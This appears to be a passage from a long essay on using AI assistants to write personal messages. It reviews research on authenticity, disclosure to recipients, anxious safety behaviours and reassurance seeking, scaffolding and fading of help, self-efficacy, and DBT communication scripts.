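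### Do senders feel that the words are theirs?

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly for a very different kind of message, "counterspeech", meaning replies that challenge objectionable posts online. The researchers had 550 people reply to two posts sceptical of Covid vaccines, one based on statistics and one on a personal story. They randomly assigned people to write alone or with one of three forms of AI help. One group could ask a chatbot anything while writing. Another had four buttons, including "Give me a hint" and "Make it clear". The third had to write a draft before AI could rewrite it. Afterwards everyone rated their own replies from 1 to 7.

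| How people wrote | Reflects my authentic thoughts | Reflects my authentic tone | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6.35 | 6.28 | 5.69 |
| With an open-ended chatbot | 5.91 | 5.83 | 5.98 |
| With preset buttons | 6.24 | 5.77 | 6.07 |
| Own draft, then AI rewriting | 6.18 | 5.74 | 6.16 |

With all three kinds of help, people felt that the reply sounded about half a point less like them and was more effective. Only the open-ended chatbot made people feel significantly less that the reply reflected their thoughts. That drop came mainly from replies to the statistical posts, where it was 0.67 points, and wasn't significant for replies to posts that told a personal story.

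The experiment doesn't quite show that writing first or using a more structured tool helps people keep their own thoughts in a message, because the three AI groups didn't differ significantly from one another. The analysis also left out about 30 people who had access to AI and never used it, which slightly weakens the random assignment. Even the lowest scores were close to 6 out of 7, so most people still felt that the replies were largely their own.

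Writing to a sister is very different from arguing with strangers about vaccines. A chatbot can supply a statistic the writer had never heard of, which would understandably feel less like the writer's own thought. A draft apology could likewise supply a regret the writer hadn't considered. But Li and colleagues found that an inauthentic tone had no clear effect on whether people were willing to post, and someone writing to her sister may care much more about sounding like herself.

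### Does it matter if people lose the skill?

Someone could argue that the skill of writing condolence letters is only a means to an end, so losing it is harmless as long as an assistant is at hand. Few people can navigate at sea by the stars, and hardly anyone thinks they are worse off for it, since satellites get them to harbour more reliably. Similarly, a man who can no longer write a condolence letter without an assistant may still visit his widowed neighbour and bring her dinner, which she probably values more.

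The comparison works best for messages that follow a formula and less well when a person doesn't yet know what they want to say. A sailor picks the harbour before switching on the satellite receiver, but people sometimes find out what they feel by trying to put it into words. One Reddit user quoted by Wang and Luppi couldn't tell anger from hurt until they began typing to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. Wang and Luppi accept that such cases blur their distinction between having a feeling and wording it. The words an assistant offers can also influence what the person feels. Wang and Luppi cite a study by Tseng and Liang in which participants worried that AI could "put words in users' mouths" and persuade them that they felt more, or less, than they did.

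This evidence is thin because it comes from a few people describing their own experience. The Reddit user was also using ChatGPT at the time. The story supports having an assistant ask questions rather than write a finished message about being angry.

The skill of finding one's own words seems worth keeping for two other reasons. Many of the conversations that matter in a relationship happen in person, in kitchens and hospital rooms, where nobody can wait for a draft. The skill also includes sounding like oneself. A recipient in Wang and Luppi's collection complained that a partner's long, emotional messages had all started to sound the same. Pursuit's *Don't let AI give your eulogy* raises the same concern about speeches at funerals and weddings, where the audience has come to hear a particular person they know.

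Battisti suggests that Jamie may have a long-term duty to become better at apologising, but no duty to give a better apology today than Jamie is able to. The clumsy one that Jamie can manage is enough. This is reassuring for most people, but it assumes that Jamie can manage at least a clumsy apology.

### When drafting removes a barrier

Without an AI's help, some people couldn't write a message at all, or could do so only with far more effort than most people need. A woman who types with her eyes may spend twenty minutes on a paragraph. A man with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may know what he regrets but be unable to put it into a sentence. Telling either of them to find their own words would protect a standard of authenticity by making it harder for them to communicate.

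Weirich makes a related argument about neurodivergent people, such as autistic people. Much ordinary politeness follows a script, but making the script obvious is taboo. She argues that this taboo puts neurodivergent people at a disadvantage, because openly acknowledged scripts can suit them better. She thinks it is a mistake to dislike a message merely because it is formulaic. She also thinks that someone who feels unable to express what the other person deserves may be showing care by getting help.

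Battisti accepts translation for second-language writers and says it could even strengthen a relationship between partners who argue across a language barrier. In the acknowledgements of both papers, he says he used ChatGPT for language support because English isn't his first language, and that the ideas and sentences remained his own. This is first-hand testimony, but it concerns proofreading academic prose rather than drafting personal messages.

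Otherwise this case rests on argument. Weirich and Battisti reason from examples and didn't ask autistic, disabled or second-language senders what they want. Many of the senders in Wang and Luppi's collection say they had the feeling but lacked the words, but the study didn't sort them by disability or first language. Some autistic people might want a full draft, some might want an explanation of why a relative was offended, and some might prefer that their relatives get used to bluntness. An assistant can't tell from a diagnosis which of these someone wants.

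Even so, the argument is strong enough to rule out a general refusal to draft. It also fits Battisti's theory surprisingly well. A woman who rejects three drafts and changes the fourth because it makes her sound angrier than she is has done much of the thinking and feeling that the theory requires. If her husband knows she has always written with an aid, he has come to know her partly through what she writes with it.

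### Should senders tell the recipient?

The main argument for a duty to disclose is that silence usually leaves the recipient believing something false. Zhu and Molnar found that recipients rarely suspect AI, so a wife who reads a tender letter from her husband will probably assume he wrote it himself unless he tells her otherwise. He knows this and benefits from it. If she finds out later, she may doubt his earlier messages too, as some recipients in Wang and Luppi's collection did. She might also want to know if he pasted her messages into the assistant, even if he wrote the reply himself.

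There are several arguments against a general duty to disclose AI help. Nobody expects a sender to declare a spellchecker or a sister's advice. A rule that covered all AI help would also force some people to reveal a disability or explain it again with every message. Disclosure may not repair much either. In an experiment by Fan, Liu and Pan, cited by Wang and Luppi, a brief disclosure only partly made up for the loss of perceived effort and authenticity. Disclosure can also hurt the recipient. A husband who confesses years later that ChatGPT wrote his wedding vows may ease his own guilt while upsetting his wife. Hass told TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* that admitting to AI help would probably reduce a sender's guilt, but that the guilt could grow if the recipient felt let down.

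These objections count against a blanket rule more than against disclosure itself. Disclosure should depend on whether the recipient is likely to draw a false conclusion that they would care about. Corrected spelling misleads nobody about anything important, but a love letter that an assistant wrote from a one-line request is misleading, and the sender should either say how it was written or write a different letter. For cases in between, a couple can agree once on what to disclose instead of labelling every text. Someone who relies on an assistant because of a disability can tell the people close to them that they use one, without giving a reason or mentioning it each time.

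Expectations may also change. If people came to assume that an assistant helped write most messages, not mentioning its help would be no more misleading than sending a printed card, and senders would have less of a duty to disclose it. They would still have to answer truthfully if the recipient asked, because saying "I wrote it myself" would be a lie, even if staying silent about the draft may be excusable.

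## When does help keep an anxious person avoiding what they fear?

Some people ask an assistant to check or write a message because they are afraid of what will happen if they send their own. The help may ease their fear that evening but leave them just as afraid the next day. Psychologists call this kind of precaution a safety behaviour, meaning something an anxious person does to prevent a feared outcome. Taking the precaution can stop the person from learning that the outcome was unlikely or bearable.

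Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, give everyday examples of safety behaviours. A man who is afraid of germs wears gloves on the bus. Someone who is afraid of stuttering keeps their sentences short and rehearses them silently. The usual treatment for such fears is exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly faces the feared thing with a therapist's guidance. Therapists have traditionally asked patients to give up their safety behaviours during treatment.

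Whether something counts as a safety behaviour depends on how real the danger is. Washing your hands after touching raw meat is sensible, as Blakey and Abramowitz point out. A mother whose ex-husband's lawyer reads all her messages has good reason to get each one checked, and a man with dyslexia may want his spelling corrected without being afraid of anything. The research on safety behaviours concerns people who take precautions against a disaster that probably wouldn't happen anyway.

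### How a precaution keeps a fear going

People with social anxiety disorder, a persistent and excessive fear of embarrassing themselves in front of others, generally come across better than they think. Friendly reactions ought to wear the fear down. Gray, Beierl and Clark (2019), in *Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder*, describe a common explanation for why they don't. A woman who plans every sentence at a party might go through these steps:

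1. She predicts a threat. If she speaks without preparing, people will think she is stupid.
2. She takes a precaution, and works out each remark in her head before making it.
3. Nothing bad happens. People chat with her and seem to enjoy it.
4. She gives the precaution the credit. She decides that people were friendly because she had prepared, and not because they liked her.

She arrives at the next party as frightened as before, and surer that she has to prepare.

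Blakey and Abramowitz use inhibitory learning, a newer theory of exposure therapy, to explain what goes wrong. According to this theory, a woman who believes people at a party will laugh at her keeps that belief after exposure, but also forms a rival memory of people being friendly. She gets better if the memory comes to mind more easily than the belief. Surprise strengthens the memory, but if she trusts her preparation, people's friendliness won't surprise her much. The memory is also tied to the circumstances in which she formed it, so she may learn only that parties are safe when she has prepared.

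Psychologists worked out these steps long before people had chatbots, so applying them to an AI assistant is an inference. Suppose a man predicts that his girlfriend will lose interest in him if he words something badly, so he runs every text to her through an assistant and changes whatever it suggests before sending it. When she answers warmly, he concludes that the checking worked, and he never finds out how she would have answered his first draft. A cold answer might not end the habit either, since he could decide that he hadn't checked carefully enough.

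### What safety behaviours do to a conversation

People who use a lot of safety behaviours tend to be anxious, but that could be because anxious people take precautions. To test whether the precautions themselves cause anxiety, Gray and colleagues paired up 96 students and had each pair hold two five-minute conversations. In one conversation, one student followed secret instructions to use safety behaviours. Half of these students practised avoidance, which meant talking less, keeping still and not talking about themselves. The other half practised impression management, which meant picturing how they looked, checking how they were coming across and trying to make a good impression.

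The table compares each student's normal conversation with the one in which they followed the instructions. All ratings are from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Normal → avoidance | Normal → impression management |
|---|---|---|
| How anxious the student felt | 20 → 34 | 17 → 22 |
| How anxious the partner thought they looked | 15 → 34 | 13 → 15 |
| How much the partner liked them | 76 → 65 | 76 → 80 |
| How much the partner wanted a similar conversation again | 75 → 48 | 77 → 76 |

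Avoidance clearly made the conversation worse for both people. Impression management had no significant effect on the partner. Gray and colleagues conclude that both kinds of safety behaviour make the person using them more anxious, but the evidence is much stronger for avoidance. Anxiety rose by 14 points with avoidance and 5 with impression management, and they report a significance test only for the two groups combined. None of the students had ever been diagnosed with social anxiety disorder. Also, anyone who follows an instruction to talk less will probably be less pleasant to talk to.

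Having an assistant polish a message looks more like impression management than avoidance. In a separate part of the research, Gray and colleagues looked at which of 28 safety behaviours went together, based on how often 164 patients with social anxiety disorder said they used each one. "Make an effort to get your words right" leaned towards impression management, though it narrowly missed the cut-off for that group. When someone has an assistant handle a whole exchange so that they reveal nothing about themselves, that is closer to avoidance.

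If this comparison holds, recipients may notice nothing wrong with a polished message. In the experiment with Google's suggested replies, people felt closer to partners who used more of them. Any harm would then be to the sender, and a happy recipient wouldn't mean the sender was becoming less afraid.

Leigh, Chiu and Clark (2021), in *Self-focused attention and safety behaviours maintain social anxiety in adolescents*, tested a precaution even closer to having a message approved. They recruited 57 pupils aged 11 to 14, about half from the most socially anxious quarter of their year group and the rest from the least anxious. Each pupil had two five-minute conversations about hobbies or holidays with an unfamiliar psychology student. In one, the pupils monitored themselves and vetted every remark, "deciding whether it is good enough to say before you say it". In the other, they focused on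 the other person and said whatever came to mind.

Watching and vetting themselves made both groups about 25 points more anxious on a 100-point scale, with the anxious pupils rising from 42 to 67 and the others from 10 to 36. Their partners thought they looked more anxious, by about 17 points, and liked them slightly less, by 6 or 7 points. Nearly half the pupils also pictured themselves in an unpleasant way, such as "the weird kid sitting in the corner", compared with 7% when they concentrated on the other person. The precautions were bad for both groups, but the anxious pupils used them far more in daily life.

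Self-monitoring put partners off in this experiment but not in the one with students, probably because the pupils also had to censor themselves, which went together with avoidance in the patients' questionnaires. Warnock-Parkes, Wild and colleagues (2020), in *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy*, describe how monitoring and censoring can strengthen the original fear. A woman who worries that she is boring monitors and censors what she says, so she seems distracted. Other people think she isn't interested in them and become less welcoming, which she takes as proof that she is boring.

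The results from the pupils may not fully apply to text messages. Nobody sees a sender hesitate over a text, so the partner has less reason to be put off. Leigh and colleagues also changed two things at once, telling pupils both to watch themselves and to vet their words, because they thought it hard to do one without the other. An assistant might separate the two. A man who hands the vetting to an assistant could spend less time thinking about himself, or more if every suggestion points out another fault.

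Therapists use the same comparison as a treatment. In the therapy that Warnock-Parkes and colleagues describe, a patient has two short conversations with a stranger, one with their usual safety behaviours and one without, and rates each straight afterwards. Later they watch recordings of both. Patients usually find that they felt less anxious, and thought they came across better, without the safety behaviours. Someone who asks an assistant to check every text could try the same comparison by sending a few unimportant ones unchecked.

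### When someone else provides the safety

An anxious person can also get a sense of safety from someone else. Reassurance seeking is asking again and again for confirmation that all is well. Researchers have studied it mainly in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted, frightening thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the fear. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* likens it to compulsively checking that a door is locked, except that the other person can also take on responsibility for whatever might go wrong. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, the relief is temporary, and in the long run the asking keeps people from learning that their fears were wrong.

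A woman who worries that she was rude to a friend might show an assistant the conversation and ask whether she was. The assistant says she wasn't, and she feels better. Ten minutes later she wonders whether she described her tone of voice accurately, so she describes it in more detail and asks again. If the friend does become distant, she can at least tell herself that the assistant said she wasn't rude.

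Clinicians have started to describe this pattern with chatbots. In *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (July 2026), Karr, a psychologist who specialises in OCD and anxiety, describes people who find new ways to ask ChatGPT whether they might have harmed someone, and people who obsessively check read receipts to see whether a relationship is safe. Unlike friends and partners, a chatbot is available at any hour. Karr argues that chatbots will also keep reassuring people when a skilled therapist would see that more reassurance is harmful.

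Karr also cites a 2025 study by Parsons and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to turn to other people when they wanted emotional support, and to the internet when they were ashamed or afraid of being judged. This suggests why some might choose a chatbot. For the woman who thinks she was rude, asking the friend would be embarrassing but would settle the question better than a chatbot could. Karr suggests that clients wait five minutes before asking for reassurance and gradually wait longer, or answer the worry with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". The article is clinical opinion about people with OCD. It reports no test of how any particular chatbot responds, and most people who ask an assistant about a text don't have OCD.

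Relatives often go further than reassurance and help an anxious person avoid what they fear, or do it for them. Psychologists call this family accommodation. A father might order for his daughter in a restaurant because she is afraid to speak to the waiter, or phone her friend's parents to decline an invitation. He does it out of kindness and she is grateful, but she never finds out that she could have managed.

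A clinical trial suggests that changing what the helper does can reduce the other person's anxiety. In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. One group had cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard talking treatment, and their parents had no treatment. For the other group, therapists saw only the parents and trained them to accommodate less, a treatment called SPACE. SPACE was "noninferior", meaning that any disadvantage compared with the standard therapy was smaller than a margin the researchers had set. According to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*, 87.5% of the children in the SPACE group improved significantly, compared with 75.5% of those who had therapy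 themselves.

Strikingly, children got better without meeting a therapist, but the trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show how many would have improved anyway. Also, 27 of the 124 children didn't complete all the sessions and assessments. Accommodation fell more with SPACE, but it also fell when parents had no treatment. Children who become less anxious presumably ask for less help, so accommodation may be partly a result of anxiety as well as a cause.

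Parents in SPACE support their child while they reduce accommodation. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes the 12 sessions in a Dutch version of the programme. Parents first learn to acknowledge that the child is frightened and to say they are confident that the child can cope. They then choose one kind of accommodation to reduce, announce the plan to the child in a letter, and stick to it before moving on to the next. An assistant that suddenly refused to write texts for an anxious user would be copying only part of this. It would also be imposing a treatment on an adult who had asked for a draft, without a parent's authority or ability to see how the person is doing.

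Neal and Radomsky (2019), in *How Do I Say This?*, tested support as an alternative to simply withholding reassurance. Participants did a kitchen task designed to make them worry about safety while a partner watched, then asked the partner for reassurance. In one group of 51, the partner withheld it, as therapists typically recommend. In the other, also of 51, the partner offered support and encouraged them to cope. Participants found support far more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations. They also asked for reassurance somewhat less often, by 0.33 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

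Support is therefore easier to accept, but it's unclear whether it is better at stopping the questions. Support and reassurance can also be hard to tell apart, and *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* says researchers haven't defined them well. For the woman who fears she was rude, "No, you weren't rude" is reassurance. "It's hard not knowing what she thought, and you can get through this evening without finding out" is support, because it leaves the question open.

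### Does it matter who gets the credit?

Of the four steps, researchers have most directly tested the last, in which the person credits the precaution. For *The Effect of Attributional Processes Concerning Medication Taking on Return of Fear*, Powers, Smits and colleagues (2008) recruited 95 people with a marked fear of enclosed spaces, most of them students. Before treatment, 55 of them took a pill containing only vitamin C, which the researchers described as a herbal supplement they were testing for its effect on memory. The treatment was to lie in a closed, roughly coffin-sized wooden box six times, for up to five minutes each time.

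Fear fell sharply, whether or not people had taken the pill. The researchers waited until afterward to tell the pill-takers what it had supposedly done. They randomly told each person that it was a sedative that had made the box much easier to bear, a stimulant that had made it harder, or a placebo with no effect. A week later everyone went back into the box without a pill. The table shows their average peak fear on a scale from 0 to 100.

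| What people believed about the pill | Before treatment | After treatment | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a sedative | 66 | 20 | 50 |
| It was a stimulant | 65 | 20 | 16 |
| It was a placebo | 65 | 24 | 16 |
| They had taken no pill | 70 | 19 | 15 |

Fear clearly returned in 39% of the sedative group, or about seven people, and in nobody in the other three groups. All the groups had the same treatment and heard about the pill only after the treatment had worked, so the difference must come from what they believed. People who thought they had taken a sedative also became less confident that they could cope in the box, and that loss of confidence statistically accounted for the return of their fear.

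This experiment is neat but small, with half an hour of treatment and only a week of follow-up. Research on patients has found something similar. *Alprazolam and exposure for panic disorder with agoraphobia* (Basoglu, Marks and colleagues, 1994) followed 40 people who had improved after eight weeks of a tranquilliser or placebo combined with psychological treatment. Those who credited the medication were more likely to relapse. That study is only correlational, and some of the patients taking the real drug may have been right that it had helped them.

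The experiment suggests that a man who thinks "it went well because ChatGPT wrote it" could lose confidence in the skill he just used and be more afraid the next time he has to speak for himself. He would be much like the people in the sedative group, who thought they had managed with help and then had to go back without it.

Unlike the assistant's draft, the vitamin pill did nothing, so people who credited it were mistaken, and a therapist could have corrected them. If the man sent the draft unchanged, he is right to credit the assistant for the wording. Telling him he had done it all himself would be flattery, and he would know it. The assistant could truthfully point out that he decided to write to his father after a year of silence, and that he pressed send. If he had found the words himself, he could take credit for them too, which is a reason to coach rather than draft for someone anxious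 about what to say.

Powers and colleagues had also hoped that people who believed they had succeeded despite taking a stimulant would do especially well. That group did no better than the placebo group. But nobody in the placebo group had a return of fear, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an extra benefit.

### The case for using a precaution at first

Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008), in *Safety behaviour*, accept that safety behaviours can interfere with treatment, but argue that therapists shouldn't reject all of them. They review experiments in which people's fear fell even though they could escape or wear protective gear, and suggest that "judicious use" of safety behaviours, especially early in treatment, can help.

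In one experiment, Milosevic and Radomsky (2008), in *Safety behaviour does not necessarily interfere with exposure therapy*, randomly assigned 62 people who were afraid of snakes to a 45-minute exposure session with or without gear such as gloves and goggles. As the title says, the gear did not necessarily get in the way. There are three main arguments for allowing it:

- It makes treatment easier to accept. Milosevic and Radomsky later found that people rated descriptions of treatment as more acceptable, and easier to stick to, if the treatment allowed some safety behaviour. Exposure can't help someone who refuses it or drops out.
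- It gets people closer to what they fear. A person in gloves may touch a snake that they would otherwise watch from across the room, and may feel more in control while doing it.
- It doesn't always prevent learning. Someone in gloves can still see that the snake doesn't attack.

The third argument matters most for messages, because what a sender can learn from a reply depends on exactly what they fear. Suppose a woman is afraid that her father will lose his temper if she mentions the money he owes her. If an assistant writes the message and he replies calmly, she learns that the subject is safe, even though the assistant chose the words. But if she is afraid that her own wording drives people away, she learns nothing about that from his reply, because he hasn't seen her wording.

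Reviews haven't settled the dispute. Blakey and Abramowitz cite a 2016 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which Meulders and colleagues found no strong evidence for adding safety behaviours to exposure therapy or for removing them. This doesn't show that they are harmless. Blakey and Abramowitz themselves judge that safety behaviours tend to interfere with therapy, and advise therapists to phase them out as soon as the patient is willing. In practice, this is close to the position of Rachman and colleagues, who mainly defend using them early in treatment.

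A more recent study also did not find the expected harm. In *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,376 exposure exercises, such as taking a bus, by 268 patients in Germany with panic disorder and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave). Using safety behaviours was not significantly associated with how much fear patients expected or felt. But the researchers recorded only whether a patient had used any safety behaviour, and this analysis didn't examine whether patients who used them recovered less well. The researchers still advise encouraging patients to do without safety behaviours.

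More encouragingly, 127 of 241 patients in the same study felt clearly less fear during the first exercise than they had predicted, and only 17 felt clearly more. People who dread sending a message in their own words may also be overestimating how bad it will feel, though riding a bus is very different from writing to a relative.

The case for judicious use is strongest when the alternative is doing nothing. Nina Vasan's socially anxious patients, who finally asked someone out with a message that Gemini helped them write, might otherwise never have asked. Like the gloves, the assistant got them close enough to the feared situation to learn something about it, and they still had to get through the date without its help.

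Help is harder to defend when a man has had an assistant approve every text to his girlfriend for a year. Judicious use assumes that someone is planning to phase out the help, which therapists call fading. A general-purpose assistant may not know that he is anxious, or that he has asked the same thing every day since January. Unless he or someone close to him decides to cut down, the checking can continue indefinitely, and his girlfriend's warm replies will keep giving him a reason to check.

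## What kind of help builds a skill that lasts?

The man who has an assistant approve every text to his girlfriend has no plan for stopping. Teachers and therapists often give just as much help at the start, but they intend to withdraw it, and some have tested how well people perform without it. This is called a transfer test, and it is needed because someone may do well during a lesson only because the teacher is helping.

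Much of this research dates from the 1970s, and all of it concerns skills other than writing an apology, such as building with blocks, holding a snake or refusing an unreasonable request.

### How a tutor fits help to a learner

Scaffolding is help fitted to what a learner cannot yet do alone, and withdrawn as the learner improves. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described it in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), after watching a tutor teach 30 children aged three to five to build a pyramid from 21 blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could, tried words first, and stepped in physically only when words weren't enough. University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things a tutor does:

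1. Gets the learner interested in the task.
2. Simplifies it, so that the learner has fewer steps to manage.
3. Keeps the learner working towards the goal.
4. Points out how the learner's attempt differs from a good solution.
5. Keeps frustration and risk under control.
6. Demonstrates how to do it well.

A friend could do all six for the woman who missed her sister's birthday dinner. The friend might suggest she write only the first line for now, then point out that "I've been so busy" sounds like an excuse. Writing the apology for her would be a demonstration, which is only one of the six.

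Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, set an exact rule for how much help to give. They built a computer program called QUADRATIC to teach algebra to 14- and 15-year-olds, with five levels of hint ranging from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step. The program gave less help after a pupil succeeded and more when they got into trouble. For example, a pupil who succeeded after a level 3 hint would get a level 2 hint the next time, while a pupil who was still stuck and asked again would get level 4.

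The researchers gave 42 pupils written tests without the program, the last of them about four weeks later. Pupils who waited longer before asking for a hint did better on these tests, even after accounting for how much algebra they knew at the start. But among the pupils who had known least, those who made many mistakes learned less, and those who asked for help more readily learned more. These are correlations from a small group. They fit the common-sense view that struggling is much more useful to people who already have some idea what to do. For example, someone who has never heard a decent apology may learn little from repeated failed attempts to write one.

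The hard part for a human tutor is holding back. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), a talk first given in 2002, describes two six-year-olds working out whether they had enough money to buy an eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one. The girl showed him how to start from ten, let him try, and stopped helping. The next day he could do it alone. Wood says a tutor should end up "mute and inactive", but he thinks that seeing someone struggle with something we can do ourselves makes us want to take over, and that resisting the urge all day is one reason teachers go home exhausted.

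### Does it matter whether the help fades?

The evidence for scaffolding is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the best-known experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) compared four ways of tutoring children. In the first, the tutor gave more help after each failure and less after each success. In the others, the tutor only demonstrated, only talked, or switched between a lot of help and very little. Children taught by the first method did far better, but each group had only eight children.

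*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 children. This time, the first method made no difference to how well children solved the problem on their own afterwards. Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the other three groups did about as well as they had in 1978. Only the original group of eight stood out, partly because those children had made many more attempts, so they may have been unusually keen. The new tutors followed the rule 69% of the time and the original ones 70%, so careless tutoring probably doesn't explain the different result.

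Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* presents this as evidence that scaffolding doesn't work that well, but that goes too far. The experiment tested one rule for adjusting help from moment to moment, with children so young that many lost concentration. It didn't test whether help should be withdrawn over weeks or months, which is what matters for someone who uses an assistant.

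Reviews of computer-based teaching in science and mathematics have looked at fading more directly, with mixed results:

- Belland, Walker and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, pooled 35 studies. Help that grew or shrank with the learner's performance worked better than help that faded on a fixed schedule.
- In *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education*, help that never faded also worked better than help that faded on a fixed schedule.
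- *Synthesizing results from empirical research on computer-based scaffolding* pooled 144 experiments and found that scaffolding improved learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average. In an interim comment on Multiplex, a site where research teams present their projects, a member of the team reported no difference between help that changed and help that stayed the same.

These reviews compare different studies, so differences in the subject taught or the pupils' age could hide a real effect of fading or create a false one. They give no good reason to think that fading in itself makes people learn more. They do give some reason to avoid withdrawing help on a fixed schedule, presumably because the help can end before the learner is ready.

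Fading may still matter more with an assistant than in a classroom. When a school course ends, so do its hints, and pupils have to manage alone even if nobody planned it. The man will still have the assistant on his phone next year, so he can keep relying on its help unless that help is gradually reduced.

### Practising a refusal

Training in assertiveness, meaning the ability to ask for things and say no without being aggressive, is closer to the conversations people bring to an assistant. McFall and Twentyman (1973) ran four experiments to find out which parts of such training work. They recruited students who found it hard to refuse unreasonable requests, and had them listen to recorded situations and respond. Different groups received different combinations of three kinds of help:

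- Rehearsal, in which they practised their response to each situation.
- Coaching, in which they heard what makes a response effective. Unlike coaching in the sense used for assistants, this was instruction that didn't depend on a conversation.
- Modelling, in which they heard a recording of someone else responding well.

Rehearsal and coaching each improved the students' responses, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Adding modelling to the two made little difference. Practising silently worked about as well as practising aloud.

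The researchers tested students without help, and the improvement carried over from situations they had practised to new ones. In a less obvious test, someone posing as a fellow student phoned them and made increasingly unreasonable demands. This test gave some evidence, though less consistent, that the training worked outside the laboratory.

Reading an assistant's draft is more like modelling than rehearsal. If the result holds for messages, a woman who reads ten well-written refusals will gain less than one who tries to write a few and learns what makes a refusal clear. But the students already knew roughly what a refusal sounds like, so examples could be more useful to someone who is writing in a second language or grew up in a family where nobody apologised.

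Good performance after training isn't always due to the training. In *Transfer of Assertion Training Across Affective Domains*, 60 male psychiatric patients rehearsed scenes with instructions, a model to copy and video replays. They then did equally well at a different kind of assertion, as if the skill had transferred, but patients who had practised a control task did just as well.

### First with help, then alone

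Phobias are hard to treat because frightened people won't practise the thing they fear. Albert Bandura's solution, described in *Self-efficacy* (1977), was participant modelling, often called guided mastery. For a snake phobia, the therapist first handles the snake while the patient watches. They then handle it together, in small steps and for short periods, with protective equipment if necessary. As the patient improves, the therapist removes the aids until the patient can do everything without them, and then leaves the patient to practise alone.

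*Generalizing change through participant modeling with self-directed mastery* (Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos, 1975) tested whether practising alone adds anything to participant modelling. Adults with phobias all went through participant modelling. One group then stopped, a second practised alone with the same feared object, and a third practised alone with a variety of them. People who had practised alone became less afraid and more confident, and their improvement extended further to things the treatment hadn't covered.

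Practising with the same object reduced fear more thoroughly and built more confidence than practising with different ones. Two years later, Bandura still argued that confidence is more secure when people master threats in more varied circumstances. Both could be true if people need to feel sure of one situation before variety helps them. For someone learning to write without an assistant, that would mean starting with a person and a kind of message they have already handled with help.

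Bandura explains the benefit of practising alone through self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a situation requires. This differs from believing that the action will work. A man may be certain that his brother would forgive him if he apologised sincerely, but also certain that he couldn't do it. According to Bandura, people judge their self-efficacy from what they have done themselves, which counts most, and from what they have seen others do, what people tell them, and how anxious they feel.

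An experiment with people who were severely afraid of snakes supports that ranking. One group handled a boa constrictor with a therapist's help and then briefly alone. A second group only watched the therapist do it, and a third had no treatment. Handling the snake raised self-efficacy the most, and watching raised it more than no treatment did.

Self-efficacy also predicted what people did after treatment. Bandura looked at those who had completed every task during treatment and then had to approach a different kind of snake. Predicting that they would all manage the hardest task again was wrong for 52% of them, while predicting success only for the fully confident was wrong for 24%. Doing something once with help evidently left some people doubting that they could do it again. The result doesn't prove that confidence caused the success, since the confident people may also have been more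 skilled.

A success raises people's self-efficacy less when they credit it to something other than themselves, as people in the vitamin pill experiment did when they believed the pill was a sedative. Bandura explains that people use their successes to judge their own ability, and that a success is weaker evidence of that ability the more help they had.

Bandura thought that frightened people should get help at first and then practise alone. Without help, many of them would be unable to start, and practising alone could later remove any remaining doubt about who deserved the credit. Some psychologists at the time argued instead that people must succeed unaided, or with help so discreet that they don't notice it, to believe in their own ability. On Bandura's view, an assistant can help a lot with the first difficult message, as long as the sender later writes some without it.

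Bandura's theory also implies, less obviously, that struggling can backfire. People judge their ability to be lower when success takes great effort than when it comes easily, so a woman who spends a whole evening on a four-sentence message may decide that she is bad at this, even if the message is well received. Making the task smaller could build her confidence more than leaving her to struggle with the whole thing.

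Bandura cites studies in which people with phobias gained more from watching someone overcome a difficulty by persisting than from watching an expert do it with ease. An assistant's instant, fluent draft is more like the expert's performance. A friend who says she needed three attempts to write to her own father may be a better example, although the studies didn't involve writing.

Encouragement by itself does little. People who are told they can cope, but get no help to succeed, are likely to fail and then stop believing the encouragement. "You don't need me for this" would be a poor answer to a man who asked for help because he is stuck.

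### A script that people fill in themselves

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) is a treatment that the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people with borderline personality disorder, who have very intense emotions and often unstable relationships. It includes a course in skills such as asking for something or refusing a request. Others now teach these skills more widely. For example, DBT worksheets appear in University of Richmond's *Improving Relationships Handouts* and in CFPCN's *Interpersonal Effectiveness Skills* (2026), a workbook for a class run by a Canadian primary care network.

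The best-known exercise is called DEAR MAN, after the first letters of its steps. Suppose a woman wants her mother to stop letting herself into the house unannounced.

| Step | What the woman does | What she might say |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | States the facts | "You came in twice this week without calling." |
| Express | Says how she feels, without assuming that her mother knows | "I get tense when I hear the door and don't know who it is." |
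| Assert | Asks clearly, or clearly says no | "Please call before you come." |
| Reinforce | Explains what her mother would gain | "I'd have time to sit down with you properly." |
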